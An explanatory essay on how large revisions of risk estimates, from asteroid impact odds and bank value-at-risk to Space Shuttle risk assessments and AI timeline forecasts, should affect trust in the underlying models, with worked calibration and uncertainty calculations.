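# How large revisions of risk estimates affect confidence in the models behind them

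## What a risk estimate claims and what it means to revise one

A risk estimate is a stated probability, rate or date for a harmful event, given certain assumptions. Engineers publish risk estimates for reactors and dams, banks for trading losses, astronomers for asteroids and, more recently, forecasters for artificial intelligence. Each estimate comes from a risk model, which consists of the data, assumptions and calculation used to produce it. A revision is a new estimate that replaces an earlier one of the same quantity. Some revisions change the figure by a factor of ten or more. People who relied on the old figure then have to decide how much to trust the new one and the model behind both.

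On 18 February 2025 NASA put the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in December 2032 at 3.1%, according to BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *Chance of asteroid hitting Earth is practically zero* (2025). Within days NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) gave a figure of 0.004%, nearly 800 times smaller. The model was sound, and the estimate changed because astronomers had more observations and could calculate the path more precisely. A faulty model led to a much smaller revision in May 2012, when JPMorgan Chase corrected the value at risk of its chief investment office. Value at risk is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only on a small, stated share of days. The bank had reported an average of $67 million for the first quarter. It changed this to $129 million, less than twice the original figure, and disclosed that it had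 used a faulty model, as InvestmentNews' *Hardy har VAR* recounts. The bank's own report later found that a formula error in a spreadsheet had lowered the original figure, according to Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013).

### The parts of an estimate

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defines risk through three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Formally, it defines risk as a set of triplets, each containing a scenario, its probability and its damage. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a current engineering textbook, still gives this definition and adds that engineers generally state the probability per unit of time.

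To interpret a published risk figure, a reader needs to know the event, its probability, the period, the conditions assumed and the uncertainty. Suppose the engineers of a hypothetical dam estimate that, with the gates maintained as they are now, water has a 1 in 1,000 chance of overtopping the wall each year, and that the true rate probably lies between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 300. The event here is overtopping, which is less severe than collapse. Over fifty years, the same dam has about a 5% chance of overtopping. A headline comparing 5% with 1 in 1,000 would suggest a fiftyfold increase even though the risk had not changed. A like-for-like comparison uses the same event, statistic, period and conditions.

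The range needs explaining, because a probability already expresses uncertainty. Kaplan and Garrick separate two ideas that are both called probability. They use "frequency" for what someone would count over many repetitions, such as floods per thousand years, and "probability" for a degree of belief. Engineers who do not know the frequency of floods can spread their belief over the possible frequencies, and the range summarises that spread. A single event, such as one asteroid's passage, cannot be repeated, so one probability expresses all the uncertainty about it.

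### Chance, lack of knowledge and model error

Risk analysts distinguish aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance in the world, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and is the only kind that new data can reduce. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, explains the difference with a die. If the die is balanced, each face has a probability of 1/6, and nobody can improve on that by studying the die longer. If it may be loaded, the probabilities are unknown, and a few hundred throws would help a great deal in estimating them.

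The 3.1% chance of impact for 2024 YR4 came almost entirely from astronomers not knowing which path the asteroid was on. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) describes the rise and fall of the figure as a well-understood pattern. An example with invented numbers shows how it happens. Suppose 1,000 possible paths fit the first observations and 10 of them hit Earth, a chance of 1%. Better observations let astronomers discard 700 paths that miss. The chance is now 10 in 300, or 3.3%, though nothing about the asteroid has changed. A few nights later, they rule out the 10 paths that hit, and the chance falls to zero. NASA's actual figures rose from 1.2% to 3.1%, then fell to 1.5%, 0.28% and 0.005% within five days.

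Lack of knowledge can concern a model's inputs or the model itself. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) sets out the distinctions the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses. (A PRA, or probabilistic risk assessment, combines the probabilities of component failures and event sequences into the probability of an accident.) Parameter uncertainty concerns inputs, such as how often a pump fails. Model uncertainty arises where experts have several defensible ways to represent something, such as how the seals of a reactor's coolant pump behave after a loss of cooling, but no consensus on which is right. Completeness uncertainty covers whatever the analysts left out, knowingly or not. Analysts can put a range on a pump's failure rate and carry it through the calculation, and they can rerun a disputed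 part of the model with each rival assumption.

Model error, in the sense that matters for revisions, is a fault in a model's structure, assumptions or code. Modellers can't account for a fault they don't know about. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses the case to show that model error can persist despite high stakes and expert attention.

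Their paper also gives a formula for how much an undetected fault could matter. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. A safety report supplies only the probability of X given A. What the reader wants is

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A).

Suppose the report puts the probability of the catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it is. The possibility of a flawed argument then adds one in a million to the total risk, a thousand times the report's own figure. If the report had said 10%, the same addition would barely change the total. These numbers are illustrative, and Ord and colleagues concede that the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is the hardest term to estimate.

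A hidden flaw could also have made the risk look too high, but the paper argues that when an estimate is extremely low, almost any other value is higher. That is a sound rule for a reader who knows only that some flaw may exist, though correcting a particular flaw can still lower the estimate, as it did in one of the paper's own cases. An analysis that formed a key part of the safety report for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in the United States, put the risk of a planet-destroying accident below 2 in a billion per year of operation. After the machine had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the argument. Earth's survival so far is weak evidence of safety, since nobody would be around to observe the alternative. Their corrected bound was lower, at less than one in a trillion per year.

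### Calibration

Probability estimates are calibrated if events happen about as often as the estimates imply. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of 100 unrelated events, about ten of them should occur. A single outcome is usually very weak evidence of whether a forecaster is calibrated. Of every 100 asteroids given a calibrated 3.1% chance of impact, about 97 should end with an estimate near zero, so the fall in the estimate for 2024 YR4 was the most likely result from a good model.

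Banks can test calibration because they make a new forecast every trading day. They count the days on which losses exceed value at risk, and regulators demand more capital when there are too many. JPMorgan had two such days in one recent quarter of 65 trading days, which brought its total to six in nine months and triggered the extra charge, according to the Risk.net article *Double VAR breach in Q2 adds $4.1bn to JP Morgan’s market RWAs*. At the 99% level regulators use for this test, about two would be expected in nine months. If trading days were independent, a perfectly calibrated model would have six or more between 1% and 2% of the time. Bad days cluster, so the real probability is higher, and the count is a reason to suspect the model but not proof that it is miscalibrated.

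Nobody can run that test on an event expected once in a million years. If the same model also predicts smaller, more common accidents, Ord and colleagues suggest checking it against those instead. Failure there casts serious doubt on the model, but a model that passes may still be wrong about the extreme cases, which often depend on different mechanisms.

### Median and mode

Some estimates give a date, and a date can summarise a forecast in more than one way. The mode is the single most likely date. The median is the date by which the event is 50% likely. The two come apart when the distribution is skewed, as forecasts of dates usually are, since an event can arrive decades late but only a little early. In this invented forecast, made in 2026, the mode is 2028 and the median falls in 2030:

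| Year of the event | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 20% | 30% |
| 2029 | 15% | 45% |
| 2030 | 10% | 55% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 75% |
| 2036 or later, or never | 25% | 100% |

A journalist who quoted "2028" in spring and "2030" in autumn would report a two-year delay although the forecaster had changed nothing.

Something close to this happened with *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, published in April 2025. At the time, one of its co-authors explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, while 2027 was still his mode. Several newspapers later compared the old mode with newer medians, a mistake the group corrected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Comparing medians, Kokotajlo's forecast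 for artificial general intelligence moved from 2028 to December 2030, and measuring from 2027 overstates that shift by a year. The group also separates a model's raw output from an all-things-considered forecast, which is the forecaster's own estimate after adjusting for what the model leaves out. A careless reader can confuse those two just as easily.

### Five causes of revision

An estimate can change for five reasons, here with the invented dam:

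1. New data: twenty more years of river records include two floods larger than any before, and the engineers raise the annual chance of overtopping.
2. A corrected mistake: a checker finds that someone entered the height of the wall in feet where the program expected metres.
3. A changed assumption: the engineers had treated the gates as failing independently, and now assume that one power cut could jam them all.
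4. A changed definition: the regulator starts to count any uncontrolled release of water as a failure, where before it counted only a breach of the wall.
5. A change in the risk itself: the owner builds a second spillway, and the dam is safer than it was.

These causes of revision have very different implications for the model. A corrected mistake is direct evidence of model error, and the checkers may have missed others. A changed assumption may also be evidence of error, depending on whether the old one was reasonable when the engineers made it. New data may leave confidence in the model unchanged or even increase it. A changed definition is not evidence about whether the old figure was right. If the risk itself changed, both figures can be correct for their own times. Paté-Cornell makes the related point that long-term risk analysis is dynamic in two ways, because accident frequencies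 and knowledge both vary. Several causes often occur together. They are hardest to separate in retrospective estimates of past risk, which are made with later knowledge, such as NASA's later estimates for early Space Shuttle flights.

### Confidence and reliability

Confidence in an estimate is how much people trust it, and it can change independently of reliability, which is how much trust the record warrants. Confidence in one number can also change independently of confidence in the method that produced it.

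After JPMorgan's loss, GlobalCapital's opinion piece *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* argued that reform or replacement of value at risk was overdue. Thomas Philippon, a New York University economist who had himself criticised the measure, was not ready to blame it for this loss. He said in Institutional Investor's *J.P. Morgan’s Trading Debacle* that the bank's huge position was exactly the kind of risk that a conventional model should capture, and suggested that the cause might be "fat fingers" (a trader's slip) "rather than fat tails" (extreme events that the model underrates). The spreadsheet error, which came to light months later, supports him to the extent that a wrong formula would spoil any method. But it doesn't entirely remove doubt about the method as banks practise it. Ord and colleagues cite audits of working spreadsheets that found error rates on the order of 88%, and a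 method that people habitually run on unchecked spreadsheets will be less reliable than its mathematics.

Forecasters can also become more confident in a method when its estimate barely changes. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project reported that its dates had become only slightly earlier, but that better modelling and evidence left its forecasters "somewhat more confident". Only a record of outcomes can settle whether the method had in fact become more reliable.

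### Why rare events produce large ratios

An estimate of 1 in 100,000 can be too low by a factor of a thousand, whereas an estimate of 30% can't be too low by even a factor of ten, because a probability can't exceed 100%. Large errors in small estimates are easy to make when data are thin. For example, if a type of pump has run for a total of 1,000 years without a failure, one common statistical convention puts its failure rate at 0.5 per 1,000 years. A single failure the following week would triple that estimate.

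A wrong assumption can distort an estimate even more when the model multiplies probabilities. If two safety pumps each fail 1 time in 100 and their failures are independent, both fail 1 time in 10,000. But if floods cause many of the failures, so that the second pump fails half the time when the first does, both fail 1 time in 200. Changing that one assumption raises the estimate fiftyfold. Paté-Cornell cites neglect of such dependencies as a main reason people underestimate the chance of failure.

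Analysts therefore compare small probabilities on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. The step from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 is as long as the step from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, and each is one order of magnitude. Kaplan and Garrick draw their risk curves this way, as did the Reactor Safety Study, the 1975 US assessment of nuclear accidents, because most of those curves would lie flat along the axis on a linear scale. On a logarithmic scale, NASA's figure for 2024 YR4 fell by 2.9 orders of magnitude from its peak, and JPMorgan's value at risk rose by 0.3. Dates must first be converted to time remaining. If a forecast made in 2026 moves from 2028 to 2032, the time remaining grows from two years to six, a factor of three.

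Ratios can also exaggerate a difference. ESA's final estimate for the asteroid was 0.001% and NASA's was 0.004%, a fourfold disagreement about a risk that both agencies had stopped worrying about. The right response to a risk depends on its absolute probability and the stakes. Ord and colleagues argue that an extra one-in-a-million chance deserves attention when a billion lives are at risk, but not when the danger is a house fire.

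Someone assessing a large revision should first find its cause, because a changed definition or a switch from mode to median can explain the whole difference. If a real difference remains, they should compare it with the uncertainty the analysts stated at the time, to see whether the analysts had allowed for a change of that size. They should then check earlier revisions of the same estimate, since a run of changes in one direction may point to a bias that no single change reveals. The last step is to decide whether to keep the method, narrow its use or drop it.

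## Finding out why the estimate changed

The first step is to compare the two published figures on the same basis, which makes some revisions disappear. Any remaining difference comes from the data, the model or the hazard itself, and an analyst who still has both models can run experiments to separate these causes.

### Swapping models and data

The experiment takes four runs. Running the old model on the old data should reproduce the old estimate, and running the new model on the new data should reproduce the new one. If either fails, somebody has misreported a figure or lost a version of the model. Running the old model on the new data shows how far the new data alone would have moved the estimate, and running the new model on the old data shows how far the changes to the model alone would have moved it.

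Take again the invented dam with a 1 in 1,000 chance of overtopping each year, and suppose its model works as follows. An extreme flood, which overtops the wall whatever the gates do, has a chance of 8 in 10,000 each year. A smaller flood, with a chance of 2 in 100, overtops the wall only if both gates jam. Each gate jams 1 time in 10, and the engineers treat the gates as independent, so both jam 1 time in 100. That adds 2 in 10,000 and brings the total to 10 in 10,000. Then twenty more years of records double the chance of the smaller flood. The engineers also drop the assumption of independence, because one power cut could stop both gates, and now expect both to jam 1 time in 20. The four runs give these annual chances of overtopping, per 10,000:

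| | Old flood records | New flood records |
|---|---|---|
| Gates fail independently | 10 | 12 |
| One power cut can jam both gates | 18 | 28 |

The estimate has risen by 18. An analyst who updates the records first will attribute 2 of the 18 to the records and 16 to the new assumption, while one who changes the assumption first will attribute 10 to the records and 8 to the assumption. Neither has made a mistake, because additional floods add more risk when the gates are unreliable, so part of the rise comes from the two changes together. Working in ratios doesn't remove the problem here, since the new records multiply the estimate by 1.2 if they are updated first and by about 1.6 if they are updated second.

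One convention, the Shapley value from game theory, averages each cause's share over every possible order. It attributes 6 to the records and 12 to the assumption. An engineer who reports only that new data explain a third of the rise hides the fact that the data's share ranges from a ninth to more than half, depending on the order.

The same method works for all five causes of revision, with the analyst undoing one change at a time. It makes sense to settle the definition first, because otherwise every later step compares estimates of different things. If the risk itself has changed, the analyst needs to run the new model once more, on the old conditions. For example, if the owner has built a second spillway, the old and new estimates describe different dams, so the analyst should apply the new model to the dam as it stood before the spillway. Comparing that retrospective estimate with the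 original one shows the effect of what the engineers have since learned, and comparing it with the new estimate shows the effect of the spillway.

### The Shuttle figures that had no model

NASA did a retrospective analysis of this kind for the Space Shuttle, the reusable spacecraft it flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011. The crews of two flights died. Challenger broke up in January 1986, on the 25th flight, after hot gas leaked past the rubber seals (O-rings) in a booster rocket and ruptured the external fuel tank. Columbia broke up in 2003 because foam from its external fuel tank had punctured its wing during launch.

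Before Challenger, managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at 1 in 100,000 per flight, and engineers put it at about 1 in 100, according to a Florida Today report relayed in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011). Even the official number varied with the speaker. In 1996, NASA's director of Shuttle operations, Bryan O'Connor, gave the agency's estimate before the accident as 1 in 10,000 (*Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, Los Angeles Times).

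The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the presidential commission that investigated Challenger, criticized the managers' figure because it implied that NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expect to lose only one. He compared it with a range safety officer's study of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, in which 121, or about 1 in 25, had failed. Excluding the early failures of new designs, 1 in 50 seemed to him a reasonable failure rate for a mature solid rocket. Great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but 1 in 1,000 was probably unattainable, and each Shuttle carried two such rockets. NASA officials objected that the study covered uncrewed rockets, and that the probability of success for a crewed vehicle was necessarily very close to 1. Feynman questioned whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it should be close to 1.

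Feynman also criticised how NASA had interpreted damage on earlier flights. Hot gas had eroded O-rings in boosters that still worked, and managers took each safe return as evidence that some erosion was acceptable. The designers had expected no erosion, so he saw every instance as a warning.

NASA's safety methods could not have produced a figure like 1 in 100,000. The National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988) describes them as largely qualitative. Engineers listed the ways each part could fail and classified each failure by its worst effect. If that effect was loss of the vehicle, managers could still approve the part by signing a waiver with a written rationale for keeping it. The procedure identified dangerous parts without estimating how often they would fail. NASA had tried quantitative analysis in the Apollo years,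 but the pessimistic results discouraged the agency (Paté-Cornell and Dillon, 2001).

*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett) lists two contractors' estimates from before the Challenger accident alongside later ones. In 1982, J. H. Wiggins Co. relied on engineering judgement and estimated the risk at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. In 1983, three years before the accident, R. K. Weatherwax took the Wiggins approach but made more use of failure data, and got about 1 in 35. Changing the inputs within roughly the same approach therefore raised the estimate at least 28-fold.

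### From Challenger to the full model

| Estimate | Chance of loss per flight | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Managers, before 1986 | 1 in 100,000 | Assertion |
| Engineers, before 1986 | About 1 in 100 | Professional judgement |
| Wiggins, 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Engineering judgement |
| Weatherwax, 1983 | About 1 in 35 | Failure data |
| Contractor's study after Challenger | 1 in 78 | Risk study for NASA |
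| NASA, 1995 | 1 in 131 | PRA of ascent and re-entry |
| NASA, 1998 | 1 in 234 | Similar, without integrating the Shuttle's elements |
| NASA, 2003–2010 | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 | Full-scope PRA |

O'Connor told the Los Angeles Times that improvements in the boosters and the orbiter had reduced the risk from 1 in 78 just after Challenger to 1 in 248 in the 1995 study. The National Academies' *Risk Management Strategy* gives 1 in 248 as that study's median for ascent alone. For the whole mission, the study's median was 1 in 145 and its mean was 1 in 131. If the 1 in 78 also covered only ascent, the estimated risk fell by about two-thirds. If it covered a whole mission, the estimated risk fell by less than half.

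The 1995 study also left out meteoroids and orbital debris. NASA later set 1 in 200 as the highest risk it would accept from them on any mission, and adding that limit to the study's mean gives 1 in 79. This largely explains why NASA's risk estimates rose after 2003, despite years of safety work. A 2006 version of the full model put the total at 1 in 67, with 3.1 losses per 1,000 flights from meteoroids and orbital debris and another 4.0 from debris that struck the orbiter during ascent. Without those two hazards, the total is about 1 in 128, almost the same as the 1995 mean. The match is partly luck, since other parts of the model had changed too, but it suggests that most of the increase came from including more hazards.

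Hamlin, Canga and colleagues trace the next revision, from 1 in 67 to 1 in 85, hazard by hazard in *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*. The team widened the definition of a normal mission to include docking and aborted ascents, corrected errors, and replaced failure rates that it judged unsubstantiated. It attributes the fall in estimated risk mainly to real improvements made after Columbia. Its figures support this, since the total fell by about 3 losses per 1,000 flights and the risk from ascent debris alone fell by 2.8. Half of the debris reduction came from the tank shedding less foam, and half from crews being able to inspect and repair damage in orbit or await rescue.

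The estimated risk from meteoroids and orbital debris rose only from 3.1 to 3.6 per 1,000. A reassessment of how easily impacts could damage the wing would have roughly doubled the estimate, but inspection, repair and rescue offset most of the increase. A reader who saw only the two totals would have missed a large correction to the model.

### Running the late model backwards

*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) applied the full model, informed by thirty years of flight experience, to earlier Shuttles. The model covered component failures, leaks, debris strikes, structural failures and human errors. For each milestone flight, the analysis used the Shuttle's design at the time but kept what NASA had since learned about how that design could fail.

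The press reported the result as 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next 16, the last of which was Challenger's. The published paper gives 1 in 12 for the first flight, according to Orr (2015). It allows for ejection seats saving the crew, which may explain some of the difference. For the last flights, the figure was 1 in 90.

These figures show how much of the change came from better knowledge and how much from repairs. The retrospective estimate of the early Shuttle's risk was 1 in 9, about 11,000 times the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. Repairs and new procedures then cut the real risk about tenfold. Comparing the managers' figure with the final estimate of 1 in 90 would therefore understate their error by a factor of ten. On the retrospective figures, the engineers also underestimated the risk by a factor of about ten. Their estimate of 1 in 100 is close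 to the final 1 in 90, but it was for the much more dangerous early Shuttle.

The risk fell unevenly. Hamlin found no appreciable improvement over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with the main hazards. Benjamin and colleagues report from the same analysis that the redesign after Challenger cut the total risk by about 40%. The risk later rose by about 80% because more debris struck the orbiter after NASA, complying with a federal directive, stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam. Changes after Columbia reduced the risk by about 35%.

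### What 25 flights can settle

The retrospective figures imply one expected loss in the first nine flights and 1.6 in the next 16, or 2.6 in all. NASA lost one Shuttle in those 25 flights. The chance of one loss or none at those rates is about 25%, so the crews as a group were only somewhat lucky. At the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, the chance of any loss in 25 flights is about 0.025%, or 1 in 4,000, so one accident was enough to discredit that figure.

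The accident count is much less useful for distinguishing among the other estimates. The probability of exactly one loss in 25 flights is 19% under the retrospective rates, 20% under the engineers' 1 in 100 and 36% under Weatherwax's 1 in 35. The case for 1 in 10 over 1 in 100 therefore depends on the engineering evidence about seals, foam and other parts.

Hamlin and colleagues had earlier compared their estimate of 1 in 85 with the record to that date, which was two losses in 129 flights, or about 1 in 65, and reported close agreement. This agreement is weak support for the model, because the model described the Shuttle of 2009 while the record covered every version since 1981. The later retrospective figures imply that the first 25 flights alone should have produced more losses than the two that occurred in all 129.

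### The objection from hindsight

John Shannon, who managed the Shuttle programme in 2011, told Florida Today that NASA now understood the real risk of the early flights, "but there was no way to know at the time." However, hindsight can also make a retrospective estimate of the total risk too high or too low. Analysts who know that a booster seal destroyed Challenger will naturally rate that failure as likely. Had the seals held and some other part failed in 1990, the same method might have produced different risk estimates for the early flights. Estimates for hazards that never caused an accident may also stay too low.

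A retrospective estimate is the right way to judge a method because it measures how much the early figure left out, whether or not anyone could have known it. Judging the people who used the method depends on what they could have known, and on that question Shannon's claim is too strong. Although nobody could have calculated 1 in 9 in 1981, engineers knew before the accidents that O-rings could fail in the cold and that foam could damage the orbiter. Benjamin and colleagues therefore call both hazards underappreciated rather than unknown. They blame overconfidence after earlier successes, as well as poor validation, including a model of foam damage that nobody had tested across the full range of flight conditions.

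They also tried to remove the effect of hindsight. In the retrospective model, they replaced the early figures for booster failure and ascent debris with end-of-programme figures, reasoning that an analyst unaware of the flaws would have rated these hazards about that low. On this calculation, the real risk just before Challenger was about five times what a detailed PRA would have given at the time. With a real risk of 1 in 10, that hypothetical PRA would have given about 1 in 50. The adjustment still relies on hindsight, since they knew which two hazards to reset.

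Still, the factor of five is the best available measure of how far the Shuttle's early history counts against PRA. The factor of 11,000 counts against managers who asserted a number without using PRA, so its only bearing on the method is as a reason to use it.

### What early estimates tend to miss

New launch vehicles generally fail more often than their PRAs predict. In *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, Cross and Vesely explain that this is partly a matter of definition. PRAs typically describe a mature vehicle, after testing and use have removed many early faults, so their estimates are not directly comparable with results from the first few flights. Benjamin and colleagues count 21 failures in the first five launches of each of 15 launch systems, a rate of 28%, compared with about 7% over the longer record.

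Williams, Ross and Nieberding, in *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, put more weight on human causes. They reviewed more than fifty failures and other serious incidents in aerospace and related systems, and found that human causes, such as inadequate testing, far outweighed faulty components. Methods that start from component failure rates will miss much of this human contribution. Their method, which scores a programme on such causes, gave a 4.46% chance of failure for one completed rocket programme whose actual rate was 6.67%, but one programme is too few to show that it is more accurate than methods based on component failure rates.

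Nuclear power offers a comparison outside spaceflight. The Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core melting at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. By the end of 2012, three such accidents had occurred worldwide in about 15,000 reactor-years, roughly four times the estimated rate. Benjamin and colleagues classify only Fukushima as a known risk. The control-room instruments that misled operators at Three Mile Island, and the operators' actions at Chernobyl, fell outside the analysis. However, the study covered American reactors and Chernobyl was a Soviet design, so some of the excess may come from counting reactors the study didn't cover.

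A conference version of the paper by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) uses cases like these to derive an allowance to add to the calculated risk of a new system. The allowance is about equal to the calculated risk for a system developed without much time pressure or new technology. It is about four times the calculated risk for a system like the Shuttle, with new technology, a pressing schedule and hierarchical management, which brings the total to five times the calculated risk. Extreme time pressure can raise the allowance to nine times the calculated risk. These multipliers come from a handful of programmes, mostly in spaceflight, and classifying the programmes by management style took a good deal of judgement. They are still better supported than the allowance of zero that an analyst assumes by publishing only the calculated risk.

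The allowance should shrink as a system matures, but successful flights alone don't justify reducing it. Benjamin and colleagues fit a smooth curve to data from several launch vehicles and found that total risk halves about every 40 flights. If the Shuttle had followed that curve, its risk would have fallen by about a third over the first 25 flights. Hamlin's flight-by-flight analysis shows almost no fall over the same period, because the faulty seals were still there.

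## Checking the revision against the uncertainty first stated

The size of a revision means little until it is compared with the uncertainty that the analysts first stated. The dam's engineers raised their estimate from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 360, and an owner who hears that the risk has nearly tripled may lose faith in them. But they had said at the start that the true rate probably lay between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 300, and the new estimate is inside that range. If they had claimed to know the rate to within 10%, the same revision would point to a serious mistake.

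Even a very small revision can be a bad sign if it is much larger than the uncertainty first stated. The physicist Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron in 1912, and fifteen years later his result was found to be off by 0.6%. The error came from a faulty value for the viscosity of air, and it was three times the standard deviation he had claimed (Henrion and Fischhoff, 2002, *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*).

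### Counting in standard deviations

A standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their centre. In a normal distribution, or bell curve, about 68% of values lie within one standard deviation of the centre and about 95% within two. A bell curve around a very small probability would extend below zero, so analysts usually draw the curve on a logarithmic scale.

Suppose the analysts of a hypothetical chemical plant put the chance of a major release at 1 in 10,000 a year. That is their median, and their 95th percentile is five times higher, at 1 in 2,000. In a normal distribution the 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the median, so on the logarithmic scale one standard deviation is

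ln 5 / 1.645 = 1.61 / 1.645 ≈ 0.98.

The analysts later revise the estimate to 30 times the old median, or about 1 in 330. The revision is ln 30, or 3.40, which divided by 0.98 gives about 3.5 standard deviations. If the original range was right and the distribution normal, a miss at least that large, in either direction, should happen about once in 2,000 cases. A fivefold revision would have been only 1.6 standard deviations, and a miss at least that large should happen one time in ten.

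The result depends heavily on the probability the published range was meant to cover, which analysts often don't specify. On a logarithmic scale, Weatherwax's figure of 1 in 35 for the Shuttle is 3.9 standard deviations from the middle of the Wiggins range (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000) if that range had a 68% chance of containing the true value, and 6.4 if it had a 90% chance. When a range is lopsided, analysts usually take the standard deviation from the side on which the new estimate falls. For the dam, this makes the revision 1.4 standard deviations if the engineers' range is read as a 90% range.

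Revisions to estimates for one-off events need a different check because those estimates have no range. The estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth had to end at 100% or 0%. When the chance is 3.1%, the standard deviation of that final value is the square root of 0.031 × 0.969, or about 17 percentage points. The fall from 3.1% to nearly zero was less than a fifth of a standard deviation, even though the first figure was many times the second.

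### When the new estimate reuses the old data

Dividing by the old standard deviation alone assumes that the new estimate is close to exact. Usually it has an uncertainty of its own, and the right divisor then depends on whether the two estimates share data. The general rule is that the variance of the revision (its standard deviation squared) equals

old variance + new variance − 2 × covariance,

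where the covariance measures how far the errors of the two estimates move together. If a second team starts from scratch with its own data, the covariance is zero and the two variances add up.

More often, analysts keep the old data and add to them. For that case the econometrician Jerry Hausman derived a simple result: if both estimates make efficient use of their data, the variance of the revision equals the old variance minus the new one. "Efficient" means that no other way of using the same data would give a more precise estimate. Suppose the error in the new estimate were correlated with the revision. An analyst could then subtract some fraction of the revision from the new estimate and make it more precise, which is impossible if the estimate is already efficient. So the two are uncorrelated. The old estimate is the new one minus the revision, and the variances of uncorrelated quantities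 add, which gives

old variance = new variance + variance of the revision.

Subtracting the new variance from both sides gives Hausman's result.

This correction can change whether a revision looks surprising. Suppose that further data on the chemical plant reduce the standard deviation only from 0.98 to 0.8, while the estimate rises fivefold. If the new estimate came from separate data, the standard deviation of the revision would be √(0.96 + 0.64), or 1.26. The rise would then be 1.3 standard deviations, and a revision at least that large happens one time in five. If the new estimate includes the old data, the standard deviation of the revision is √(0.96 − 0.64), or 0.56. The same rise is then 2.9 standard deviations and should happen only about once in 230 cases, because data that reduce the uncertainty so little should not change the estimate much.

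Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, give the equivalent rule for analysts who treat probability as degree of belief. The variance before a study equals the expected variance after it plus the variance of the change in the mean. A study expected to settle a question is therefore likely to change the estimate a lot, and that change should not count against the earlier estimate.

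Hausman's result covers revisions that come from more data. When analysts also change an assumption, as the dam's engineers did with the gates, the old estimate was not efficient in his sense, and the formula can fail. For example, if the new range is wider than the old one, the formula gives a negative variance, which is impossible. A range that widens after analysts have learned more usually means that the first one was too narrow, though surprising data can occasionally widen a sound range. In such cases it is safer to report the revision relative to the old standard deviation and relative to the old and new ones combined, and to see whether the conclusion changes.

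### How often stated ranges have failed

All these calculations take the first range at face value. Historical records of measurements and forecasts show how far that is justified.

Laboratory work illustrates one cause of narrow ranges. Youden (1961) explains in *Systematic errors in physical constants* that experimenters often estimate their error from a series of observations made under carefully controlled conditions. The scatter in repeated readings reveals random error, but not the error from a badly calibrated instrument, which shifts every reading by the same amount.

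Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) examined past measurements and recommended values of physical constants, such as the speed of light, and found a consistent bias towards understating the actual errors. Their "surprise index" is the share of new results that differ from the old result by more than 2.3 times the old standard deviation. With accurate ranges and a normal distribution, the index would be 2%, but it was between about 10% and 40%, according to Hammitt and Shlyakhter.

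In *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis* (1994), the physicist Alexander Shlyakhter extended the test to larger data sets, pairing the earliest measurement of each quantity with the most recent. He kept only pairs in which the new standard error was at most a quarter of the old one, so that he could treat the new value as the true one. This left 79 pairs for the properties of elementary particles, 185 for the magnetic moments of atomic nuclei and 76 for neutron scattering. Between 15% and 30% of the old values were off by more than two standard deviations, where a normal distribution predicts 5%. About 5% were off by more than four, roughly 700 times the predicted share. He had excluded errors of ten standard deviations or more as probable blunders, so the true record was worse. Soil samples from a former uranium plant at Fernald, Ohio, showed a similar pattern when lawyers had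 about 200 measurements repeated for a court case.

Forecasts did worse than measurements. Shlyakhter compared United Nations population projections from the early 1970s with the figures for 1985, and US government projections of energy use with the figures for 1990. He fitted both with a curve under which almost half of all outcomes lie more than two standard deviations from the forecast. The forecasters had published low and high figures without probabilities, so he assumed a 68% chance that the true value would fall between them. This was generous, since a higher percentage would have made the forecasters look more overconfident. However, some of them may have meant the low and high figures as scenarios. In that case, the results show how poorly such figures work as error ranges, rather than how badly the forecasters judged their own uncertainty.

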